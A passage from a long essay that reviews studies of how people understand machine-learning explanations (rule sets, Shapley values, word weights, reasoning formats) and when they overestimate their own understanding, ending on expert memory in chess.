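So anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the gap, because it appeared even when participants had not made a guess. The result fits the idea that the coefficients took people's attention away from the apartment, but this evidence is indirect because nobody recorded what participants looked at. The number of features had also made little difference to catching mistakes in the earlier experiments. If the amount of information were the cause, people should have caught clearly fewer mistakes with eight coefficients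 than with two. Seeing the calculation may also have made a price look justified, which a warning could correct too.

The formula contained the information needed to foresee the mistake, because the researchers had used its large figure for bathrooms to design apartments that the model would overprice. Gao and colleagues used their bracket-counting circuit to find inputs that would make their model fail. In both studies, a short description helped people who were looking for a failure, whereas the participants in the apartment study were trying to price apartments.

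Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimates first, and hiding the model's workings until someone asks to see them. They note that their participants were members of the public using simple linear models in one setting. Experts, or people using another kind of model, might behave differently.

### Which kinds of length slow readers down

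A set of rules can be long because it contains many rules, long rules, new concepts or repeated conditions. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, tested these separately. They invented aliens with particular tastes in food, or with illnesses that needed particular medicines, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

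The researchers wrote sets of rules by hand to resemble rules that software might learn. A rule could be as simple as "if the alien is sad, it wants vegetables and candy, or spices". For each question, participants saw a set of rules, the alien's situation and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiments with two more tasks. In one, participants used the rules to work out a recommendation themselves. In the other, they said whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. The first study recruited 600 people and the second 900. The table gives the estimated seconds each change added to a correct answer.

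| Change to the rules | Food, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Food, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more item in a rule's recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more mention of the relevant conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the new concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

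Longer rule sets took longer to use. Going from two lines to ten added nearly half a minute in 2018 but less than ten seconds in 2019, so the time added per line can vary. In every experiment, a new concept added more time than an extra line or a repeated condition. Repeating a condition had a clear effect in only one of the four experiments after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Lage and colleagues point out that designers of rule-learning software have worked to reduce overlap between rules, but that shorter rule sets and fewer new concepts might help readers more.

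The 2019 evidence on length is a little weaker than it may look. Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines had a statistically significant effect only for food, but their table shows one only for medicine. The estimates for the two settings are close, so this discrepancy does not change the overall conclusion.

People also liked longer rule sets less. In 2018, going from two lines to ten lowered their ratings by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. In 2019, they rated rule sets with more lines, longer recommendations or more new concepts as harder to use. However, participants earned a fixed fee, so they may have disliked long rules partly because working more slowly reduced their hourly pay.

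The effects on accuracy were much smaller. In the 2018 study, accuracy fell slightly as the number of lines grew and rose slightly as the number of new concepts grew, but both trends were clear only for medicine. In the 2019 study, none of the changes significantly affected accuracy. Both studies told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people probably coped with harder rules by taking more time. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the second study, adds that accuracy was much lower when participants had a time limit. A busy reader might therefore make more mistakes with a long description.

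Both studies also excluded people who failed practice questions, which left only 367 of the 900 participants in the 2019 study. Lage and colleagues had designed the tasks with experts in mind, so they think many of the excluded participants found the rules too hard. The small effects on accuracy therefore apply to people who were already comfortable with logical rules.

### The cost of a new name

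The last row of the table matters most for compression. Writers often shorten a text by giving a name to something that keeps coming up, and both teams expected this to save readers time. Here is how it could work for two rules in a loan model:

| Spelled out | With a new name |
|---|---|
| | "Stretched" means high debts or a missed payment |
| Refuse if the applicant has high debts or a missed payment, and a low income | Refuse if stretched, with a low income |
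| Refuse if the applicant has high debts or a missed payment, and under a year in work | Refuse if stretched, with under a year in work |

Each rule on the right is shorter and contains only two conditions. But participants took 8 to 15 seconds longer with rules that relied on definitions like this than with rules that spelled everything out. They also tended to find the rules with definitions harder to use or less satisfactory.

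Naming does not always shorten the whole text, because the definition takes up space too. If a combination of $k$ conditions appears $r$ times, spelling it out takes $kr$ mentions. Naming it takes $k$ mentions for the definition, one for the name being defined and $r$ for its later uses. The named version is therefore shorter only if:

$$kr > k + 1 + r, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad (k-1)(r-1) > 2$$

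Naming a combination of two conditions saves space only if the combination appears at least four times. In the 2019 experiments, each named concept appeared only twice, so naming probably didn't shorten the whole set of rules, though it did shorten the individual rules.

Some of the delay came from the extra lines the definitions added. There were three definitions on average, which would account for most of the delay at the 2018 rate of three to four seconds per line, but well under half at the 2019 rate. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions may make a rule set harder to scan, or that people would rather answer a question from one long line than from two short ones.

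Explanations may be easier to follow when they use names readers already know. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind, and that each can be a "chunk" of several pieces of information. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for people who have heard of those agencies. Lage and colleagues also cite a study of logic programs in which adding intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made the programs quicker to follow. Participants in their own study saw a different alien in every question, so they had no time to get used to its vocabulary.

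When a description compresses by defining new terms, a human reader has to look them up until they become familiar. The scheme that Ayonrinde and colleagues use to measure sparse autoencoders leaves this work out of the bit count, because it assumes a recipient who gets the dictionary once and can then decode every message without forgetting or looking up an entry. The work belongs in the term that Gauderis and colleagues call $L_{\text{int}}$, the effort of relating a model's parts to concepts the reader already has.

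Unfamiliar concepts could slow readers considerably. If each of the 65 or so active items in the GPT-2 autoencoder took about six seconds to process, as a new concept did in the 2019 experiments, a reader would need six and a half minutes per token. This is a crude extrapolation from a task about alien menus, and researchers would normally look at only a few items. But it suggests that a name is worth adding when the reader already knows it or will use it often enough to learn it. Otherwise it may be better to spell out the combination, even if that makes the explanation longer.

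### Short explanations of larger models

A formula with two features is a complete description of the model that uses it. Most explanations of larger models leave a great deal out. Hase and Bansal tested whether such explanations help people predict a neural network's answers on film reviews, which it classed as positive or negative, and on personal records, from which it predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They compared four methods and a combination of all four:

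| Explanation | What the reader sees | Change in accuracy, film reviews | Change in accuracy, income records |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The five words or facts with the most influence, and their weights | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that is usually enough to produce the same answer | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | A similar example, and the features that make it similar | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that changes the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 |
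| Composite | All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

The changes are in percentage points. Only LIME's effect on the income records was statistically significant, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. When the researchers grouped the results by task, the prototype explanations improved people's predictions about edited inputs by 9.5 points, give or take 8.6. With 20 comparisons in all, one significant result would likely occur by chance. The study was also small, so it could easily have missed modest benefits.

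The composite explanations gave readers the most information and received the second-highest ratings for both kinds of data, but they did not clearly help readers predict behaviour. The shortest explanations did not clearly help either, and one of Hase and Bansal's examples shows why. The network classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The anchor explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that a review containing it would probably get the same answer.

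Participants then had to predict the answer for an edited sentence that began "A teary film". The edit had removed the only word in the explanation, so the rule no longer applied and gave readers no basis for a prediction. The network's answer changed to negative, but only seven of the 13 people who saw this item with one of the explanations predicted the change. The one-word rule correctly gave a sufficient condition for the original answer, but participants needed to know what the network would answer without that word.

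On another review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", five of six people who saw the LIME or prototype explanation correctly predicted the network's answer to an edited version, compared with three of six before they saw it. LIME had picked out "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, and the edit kept both. The short explanation helped here because it happened to cover what mattered for the question.

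### Predicting an answer and changing it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested what participants had learned about a model by having them edit its inputs as well as predict its answers. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, a task on which people are right about 60 per cent of the time and the models almost 90 per cent. Participants first guessed the model's answer. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in that answer, without changing the reviewer's opinion of the hotel. They could see the model's response to each edit.

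During training, one group saw highlights on the words that influenced the model. A test review without highlights followed every two training reviews. The study used this order partly because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they learned from one stage to the next.

The simpler of the two models added up a weight for each word in the review. Even with access to these weights, people did not learn to predict it:

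| Test results for the simpler model | No explanation | Word weights during training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the model's answer | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Average reduction in the model's confidence | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |
| Reviews on which edits reversed the answer | 15% | 16% |

Neither group could predict the model much better than chance, since random guessing would be right about half the time. People who had seen the weights reduced the model's confidence by more, but they reversed its answer hardly any more often. The benefit was much larger during training, when the highlights were visible. People then reversed the answer on 37 per cent of reviews with highlights and 8 per cent without them.

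People failed to predict this model's output even though it is linear, like the apartment model that people predicted well. But a review contains many words, each with its own weight. In a made-up example, the model labels a review fake if its score is above zero. A reader who has learned that "family" adds 0.9 and "photographs" subtracts 0.4 expects a score of 0.5 and predicts that the model will label the review fake. If the other 50 words together subtract 0.8, the true score is −0.3 and the prediction is wrong.

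Yet deleting "family" would lower the score by 0.9 regardless of the other words. A reader who knows only a few of the weights can therefore raise or lower the score without being able to predict its final value. Arora and colleagues similarly argue that people may learn some of a model's associations without understanding how they combine. They think editing tasks can detect this partial understanding where prediction tasks miss it.

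The second model was BERT, a Google language model that the researchers had adapted to the task. None of the explanations clearly helped people predict its answers. LIME and another popular method, which both highlight the words that matter in a particular review, did not help people lower BERT's confidence either. The researchers also trained a simpler, linear model to imitate BERT and showed participants its word weights, sometimes with a list of the words that counted most overall. These participants were significantly better at lowering BERT's confidence.

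This is one of the better results for compressed explanations. The linear model only approximated BERT, but its weights were the same for every review, so readers could apply what they learned from one review to the next. Readers may learn little about other cases from an explanation of a single answer, even if it is more accurate about that answer.

### When a shorter description should help

Across these studies, the length of a description matters less than what readers can work out from it. People could predict the apartment model because its short description was complete, so they only had to multiply and add a few numbers they could see. The weights of a few words in a hotel review are even easier to take in, but they leave out most of the calculation. We should expect a short description to help people predict a model when they can work out the answer from that description alone, or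 nearly so.

Other tasks need less explanation. People may need to know only one strong influence on a model's answer to change it. They may not need any description of the model to notice that it has been given an unusual case, and the apartment experiments suggest that they should look at the case first. The best length for an explanation can therefore differ between tasks, even for the same model and reader.

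Some small circuits are more likely than others to help people predict a model's behaviour. The circuit for closing quotations is short and nearly complete for its task, so a reader who understands its parts should be able to predict the model on simple new strings of code. Like the highlighted words in a hotel review, a few active items from a large autoencoder may show a researcher how to steer the model, but the rest of the model's activity could still change the outcome. Testing the same readers on prediction and editing with both kinds of explanation would be a fairly direct way to compare them.

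Two descriptions with the same number of bits could contain different numbers of unfamiliar concepts, and the alien experiments suggest that the one with fewer would be quicker to use. A method that minimises only bits would not distinguish between them.

### Replacing the human reader

Trials like these are slow, and Arora and colleagues needed 90 minutes with each participant. Lage and colleagues suggest using simpler tasks to save effort, since the same kinds of complexity slowed people down whether they were working out a recommendation or judging the effect of a change to the facts. They also found that people gave higher difficulty ratings when they took longer. But rating how hard an explanation is to use differs from rating how good it is, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that quality ratings predicted success.

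Some evaluations go further and replace the person with another model. Arora and colleagues describe one method in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher" model, and an explanation scores well if it makes the student more accurate. When they reviewed such automated measures in 2021, they knew of none that had been shown to correlate with a human measure of an explanation's quality.

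A language model could now read the same rules as the participants and answer the same questions. This would be an inexpensive way to test whether a description contains enough information to predict a system's behaviour. If a capable language model can't predict the system from its description, a person probably can't either. For example, neither a person nor a model can tell from the word "bittersweet" alone what the film-review network will do with "teary".

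A language model's success at predicting behaviour would be weaker evidence that people would succeed too. A language model can add up eight terms as easily as two, so its predictions of the apartment model may get no worse when the formula grows, whereas people's errors doubled. A new name also might not slow it down as it slowed the people reading about aliens. People struggled in these experiments largely because their time, memory and attention were limited, and a language model has different limits.

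Researchers could check a language model that stands in for people by giving it experiments whose human results are already known. It should predict the apartment model better from two visible coefficients than from none, and worse from eight. It should also be more likely to accept the price of the three-bathroom apartment when shown the formula. A language model that failed to reproduce these patterns could still screen out descriptions with missing information, but researchers would need people to choose among the rest.

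## Whether people can tell when they have not understood

People who predict a model badly can still make sensible decisions if they know their limits, because they can ask for more information or leave the choice to someone else. They are less likely to do either if a neat explanation has convinced them that they understand. Psychologists have studied this false confidence for more than twenty years, mostly with household objects, and several research teams have since looked for it in people who read explanations of AI systems.

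### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the name "illusion of explanatory depth" to the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one can explain. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
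2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote out how four of these things work, step by step, linking the steps in a chain of causes.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

Participants rated their understanding of the four things again as they went along, and gave lower ratings after trying to write an explanation. In two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, ratings dropped by 0.49 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 31st percentile.

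People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (the capitals of countries), stories (the plots of films) or procedures (how to cook pasta). General overconfidence should have affected all of these ratings, so something about mechanisms seems to make people's understanding of them especially hard to judge.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists four reasons psychologists have suggested for why people overestimate their understanding. People mistake a vague mental picture of a thing for a memory of how it works. They can name its main parts and assume they also know what happens inside those parts. They have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, so they can't check theirs as easily as they can check whether they have named a capital city. And they rarely practise explaining mechanisms, so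 they seldom discover that they can't explain them.

Naming the parts is the most worrying of these for compressed explanations. Someone who has learned the labels "position signal" and "type signal" from the circuit for closing quotations may feel they know how the model closes a quotation, yet be unable to say what the attention head does with the two signals. Experts also have this illusion of understanding, so a technical background may not protect a reader.

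### What lowers the ratings

People may give high ratings partly because they confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, tested this by asking 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, including a stapler, a car and an air fryer. Half saw pictures of whole devices, and the others saw the same devices with their parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet open.

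The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed parts. The whole device got the higher rating in 40 of the 41 cases. The exception was a spray bottle, for which the two ratings were almost equal. A second experiment replaced the pictures with true-or-false questions. Students who had answered questions about mechanisms gave lower ratings than students who had answered questions about functions, although nobody told them whether their answers were right. Rewording the rating question can have a related effect. In an earlier experiment that Zemla and Corral describe, people overestimated their understanding less when they rated how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, instead of how the pen works.

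A compressed explanation also hides most of a system's parts, so it could make people feel they understand more in the same way. But a photograph of a stapler is not an explanation, and the experiment with pictures did not test what the students knew. It shows that hiding the parts makes people feel more knowledgeable, but not which group judged its own knowledge more accurately.

Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings after trying to explain something, and the usual interpretation is that they had discovered gaps in their knowledge of it. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on that interpretation. In three experiments, people rated six things, explained one of them and then rated all six again. In the second and third, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything.

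| Average fall in rating, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the thing they had explained | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| For the things they had not explained | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| After copying a text | Not tested | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Trying to explain how a zipper works made people less sure that they understood helicopters. In the third experiment, it also made people less sure that they understood how snow forms and how trade with China affects Americans. Explaining did not cause all of the drop, because people who only copied a text also lowered their ratings, by about half as much in the second experiment. More people also seem to have dropped out of the groups that had to write explanations, which could have skewed the comparison. However, the effect was smaller in the experiment with more dropouts.

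These results suggest that explaining makes people humbler in general. That might still be useful, but it makes a fall in ratings hard to interpret. A reader who tries to explain a circuit and then feels less sure of it may have found a gap, or may have become less sure of everything, including the parts they had understood.

Gaviria and Corredor tested whether distraction makes the illusion worse. They asked 255 students about events in their country's history, and some had to hold a difficult pattern in memory while they gave their first ratings. The harder memory task had no direct effect on the illusion. In a later, unplanned analysis, students overestimated their understanding more if they did worse on the memory tasks, and less if they scored higher on a test of analytical thinking.

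### Users of feature-by-feature explanations

Chromik and colleagues looked for the illusion in people using a common kind of AI explanation. Participants played the part of private lenders on a website where people request loans. An AI model predicted the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. The model was a random forest, in this case 100 decision trees that vote on the answer, and it used seven facts about each request. Nobody could follow all 100 trees, so the website showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction:

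$$\text{predicted risk} = 32\% + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_7$$

The 32 per cent is the share of requests in the data that ended in default. Each $\phi$ is a Shapley value, one fact's share of the difference between that 32 per cent and the prediction for this borrower. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the predicted risk by seven percentage points.

Seven numbers are a very short description of a vote among 100 trees, and they add up exactly to the prediction. But they describe only one borrower. Suppose a made-up model predicts a risk of 70 per cent for anyone who has both high debts and a missed payment, and 10 per cent for everyone else. If half of all applicants have high debts, and half of each group have missed a payment, the average risk is 25 per cent. The Shapley values for two applicants are:

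| | High debts and a missed payment | High debts only |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 25 | 25 |
| Contribution of high debts | +22.5 | +7.5 |
| Contribution of payment record | +22.5 | −22.5 |
| Predicted risk | 70 | 10 |

Both columns are correct, but a reader who has seen only the applicant with both problems might conclude that high debts add 22.5 points to anyone's risk. That reader would then expect the other applicant's risk to be nearly 50 per cent, when it is 10 per cent.

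Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people supervised by a moderator on a video call and 107 online workers who took part alone. Participants explored the explanations for up to ten minutes and rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more, and 7 meant they knew how much each value mattered and how the facts interacted. The average rating was 4.60 in the moderated group and 4.75 online.

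Participants later answered eight questions about what the model would predict. In six, they chose among five ranges of risk, and in the other two they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. The moderated group got 2.85 right and the online group 2.66, so both had learned something, but they got only about one more right than they would have by guessing. By the end of the study, 63 per cent of the moderated group and 72 per cent of the online group had lowered their ratings.

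The online workers rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing the model's predictions without explanations, and 0.42 higher after seeing the explanations. Some of that rise may have come from spending more time with the model. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the prediction test, so the study can't show whether their actual understanding also rose.

### Filling in what an explanation leaves out

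Generalising from one borrower to all of them is one way to read more into an explanation than it contains. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) measured this tendency more broadly. The researchers showed 200 people four kinds of explanation of a model that diagnosed diseases. For each kind, participants judged one statement that the explanation settled and one that it left open, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation".

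When the explanation contained enough information to judge a statement, people were right 85 per cent of the time with a chart of how two measurements affected the prediction, and 68 per cent with a ranking of the measurements by overall importance. They were right 53 per cent of the time with a counterfactual, which gives a small change that would reverse the prediction, and 50 per cent with a description of the model's structure. With all four types of explanation, people did worse on statements that they did not have enough information to judge. For example, a ranking by importance does not show whether a higher insulin level raises or lowers the predicted risk, but many people thought they could tell from it.

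Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations are also the most misleading, but their results support this better for some comparisons than for others. People recognised an explanation's limits more often when it used counterfactuals than when it showed the model's structure, but the two easiest explanations were not clearly worse than the structure. More troubling, people who read too much into an explanation were surer of their answers than people who correctly said they couldn't tell.

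In *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026), three of the same researchers, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, studied how these mistakes arise and how to correct them. They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. One of the explanations was a set of curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. All nine used the steepness or shape of the curves to judge which facts had mattered most to the applicant's current score. The curves don't show this, because changing a fact could alter the score a great deal even if that fact had contributed little to the current score.

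Seeing three explanations side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes. People tended to pick a favourite, use it to answer every question and treat the other explanations as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question often failed to correct the mistakes too, because it never told people what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

The researchers then built a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation did not contain the answer to a user's question, and tested it in an online study with 316 people. One group saw only an explanation, with a short note on what it showed. A second group could also question a limited version of the chatbot, which pointed out when the answer was missing. A third group used the full version, which then supplied an explanation that contained the answer. Everyone took the test without the chatbot, on applicants they had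 not seen before. The table shows how often they correctly answered "cannot tell from this explanation".

| What people had during practice | List of contributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that pointed out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied the missing explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Most questions that people asked the chatbots (77.5 per cent) went beyond what the explanation contained, so the chatbots must often have told them that the explanation could not help. Better scores probably did not come only from learning to answer "cannot tell" more often, because that habit would have hurt people on questions that the explanation did answer, and those who had used the full chatbot did better on these questions than those who had only the explanation. A more serious objection is that some of the improvement may be due to extra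 time, since the chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study.

The groups did not clearly differ in how easy they found the explanations to understand, even though one group was two to four times as good as another at recognising what was missing. Ease ratings alone would therefore not have shown the chatbot's main effect.

Every compressed explanation leaves something out, so its readers have many chances to make this kind of mistake. A note about what the explanation covers probably won't be enough, because the group that did worst had one. Addressing the specific wrong conclusion that readers are likely to draw may help more. The single loan rule, for instance, could come with a warning that it does not show whether an applicant with a high income is safe from refusal.

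### Six ways to lay out an AI's reasoning

Language models can also write out the reasoning behind an answer. People use this text to decide whether to trust the answer, though it may not be a faithful record of the computation that produced the answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, September 2026) compared six ways of laying out this reasoning.

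The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 to solve problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge, and kept 27 that it answered correctly in all six formats. For nine of these, they planted a single error in some of the solutions, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise. Fifty people, recruited in university classes, each worked on three problems and saw all six formats for each. They identified the important steps in one problem, looked for errors in another, and rated how much they would rely on the reasoning in the third.

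| Format | What the reader sees | Chose it as most helpful overall | Found the planted error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer with no extended reasoning | 3 of 50 | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Step by step | A plain sequence of steps | 11 of 50 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Majority vote | Several attempts and how far they agree | 0 of 50 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
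| Plan first | A plan, then the steps that carry it out | 13 of 50 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Subproblems | Smaller questions, answered in order | 11 of 50 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template | A general method, then its use on this problem | 7 of 50 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

The remaining five people saw no difference between the formats. The figures for finding the error include only people who pointed to a particular step. A false alarm means someone suspected an error in a correct solution or could not decide whether it had one.

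In every format, between 92 and 96 per cent of people shown a solution with a planted error did not accept it as correct, but their ability to find the error differed between formats. Of the people who pointed to a step, 21 of 22 chose the right one with plain steps, compared with 12 of 21 with a plan. A gap this large would be unlikely by chance alone. Of those who found the error, 10 of 21 with plain steps also identified its type, compared with none of the 12 with a plan.

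Lim and colleagues also emphasise that people raised more false alarms with the formats they preferred. That evidence is much weaker, because only two people raised false alarms with plain steps and only five with either a plan or subproblems. The overall preference for plans was also slight, at 13 votes to 11.

In votes on more specific questions, plain steps came top for showing clearly how the problem was solved (21 of 50) and for making incorrect steps easy to detect (16). But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 people chose the plan, 15 chose subproblems and only four chose plain steps. People could partly tell which format helped them check the work, but they drew their confidence from other formats.

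The study does not show that shorter explanations are better. The direct answer had the least reasoning to read, and people found the error in it only 60 per cent of the time. They were also the least willing to rely on it and the most inclined to check it. Plain steps did best, perhaps because each step followed from the one before and readers did not also have to match it to a plan or template. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the formats differed in length, wording and detail as well as structure. The planted errors were also not fully comparable, since errors in the general-knowledge problems appeared only in the subproblem and template formats.

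### Length, structure and fluency

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the length of explanations directly. The researchers asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probability it assigned to its answer, and called the difference the calibration gap. In one illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 46 per cent, but a person who reads the explanation estimates 95 per cent.

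In the main comparison, 179 of the participants read explanations of three lengths, worded to express low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. People also overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations. Wording that matched the model's own confidence narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy, and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. Newer models would make fewer errors, but that is no reason to think people have stopped treating length as a sign of quality.

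This seems to conflict with Zemla and Corral's experiment, in which people felt they understood a device better when they saw less of it, but the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. Steyvers and colleagues asked people whether an answer was right, and a long explanation may look like evidence of careful work. Zemla and Corral asked people how well they understood a mechanism, and people who can't see the parts in a picture aren't reminded of what they don't know. A short explanation could therefore make someone overestimate how well they understand a system, and a long one could make them too sure that its answer is correct.

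Irrelevant material can inflate confidence too. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane and became more confident that they could do it themselves, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". In another, people rated their understanding of neuroscience more highly when shown pictures of brain activity than a bar graph with the same information. Neither effect depends on brevity, but both fit the idea that people judge their understanding partly by fluency, the feeling that something is easy to take in.

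People may judge their own abilities in the same way when a language model helps them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which people used a language model to solve logical reasoning problems. They scored about three points higher than would be expected without the model, but overestimated their scores by about four points. Koch suggests that they judged themselves by the quality of the output, much of which the model had produced.

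The most plausible common cause of these results is fluency, or how easy an explanation is to take in. A tidy diagram, a clear plan and a confident page of prose can all be fluent, whatever their length. Brevity would then lead to overconfidence mainly when it makes a mechanism look simple or hides the parts that would remind readers of what they don't know. Structure may do so when it makes reasoning look organised without making the errors easier to find. This is an inference from separate studies, and settling it would take an experiment that varies length, structure and ease of reading independently while keeping the information the same.

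### Explaining, predicting and seeing the result

If people can't rely on the feeling of understanding, they need some way to test their understanding. Chromik and colleagues asked participants to write 50 to 100 words on how the loan model worked, then answer the eight prediction questions, and finally look at their results. Participants gave a new rating after each stage.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Moderated group | Online group |
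|---|---|---|
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After making predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Writing an explanation caused a clear drop in the ratings only in the moderated group. Those participants spent almost 11 minutes on the explanation, compared with less than seven online, and they knew a moderator was present. The online group's ratings fell by 0.14, about as much as Meyers and colleagues found in people who had only copied out a text. Asking readers to explain a system to themselves may therefore do little unless they make a serious effort.

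Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which people lowered their ratings of how well they understood a political policy after explaining how it works, but not after listing reasons for it. Someone reviewing an AI system should similarly have to explain how it reaches its decisions, since listing reasons to trust it might not lower their confidence that they understand it.

Making predictions did not lower the ratings in either group, although most of the answers were wrong. Only seeing their results had a clear effect on both groups, and the online group's average rating fell by a full point. People apparently can't tell how well they are doing just from making predictions.

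Feedback of this kind makes readers less sure of themselves and, unlike writing an explanation, also shows them which cases they got wrong. It took less time than writing an explanation. The eight predictions took about three minutes online and seven in the moderated group. Participants also saw the Shapley values for each case alongside the model's answer, so they could work out where their reasoning had failed. Koch cites a similar finding from a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues. Explanations that made clear how human and model reasoning differed improved people's judgment of their own abilities.

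But Chromik and colleagues did not test participants again after the feedback, so the lower ratings show only that people became less confident. They don't show that people understood the model better or could judge which of their predictions to trust.

Feedback can also give false reassurance if the test cases are too ordinary. The single loan rule in the earlier example disagrees with the model on 50 of 1,000 applications. A reader who practises on eight applications chosen at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of those 50. In that case, the reader would get every prediction right by applying the rule, and finish the test more convinced that the rule fully describes the model. Test designers therefore need to include cases that the compressed explanation gets wrong.

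## How experts and novices differ

Someone who already knows a subject can get more from a short description of it than a beginner can. Psychologists trace much of this advantage to memory. Experts, like everyone else, can hold only a few items in mind at once, but they have learned through practice to recognise large patterns as single items. They also tend to sort problems by the principle behind them, while beginners often sort them by appearance.

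### Remembering chess positions

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. The positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces.

The researchers also scattered the pieces from some positions at random. On these boards the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from more than a better memory. Real positions contain arrangements that strong players have seen many times, and these are mostly missing from random boards.

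Chase and Simon found these arrangements by timing the players as they placed the pieces. They treated a pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk, meaning a group of pieces remembered as one item. Pieces in the same chunk were often neighbours of the same colour that defended each other. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks involved chains of pawns, a castled king or clusters of pieces of one colour.

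| Real middle-game positions | Master | Amateur | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces placed correctly after five seconds | about 16 | about 8 | about 4 |
| Average pieces in the first chunk recalled | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Average number of chunks recalled | 7.7 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

The master's first chunks were larger, as Chase and Simon had predicted, but the master also recalled more chunks, which they had not expected. They suggested that the master might have linked chunks into bigger structures or worked out where some pieces should be. The study had only one player at each level, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the main result matched earlier work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, more recent research found that masters do slightly better on random boards too.

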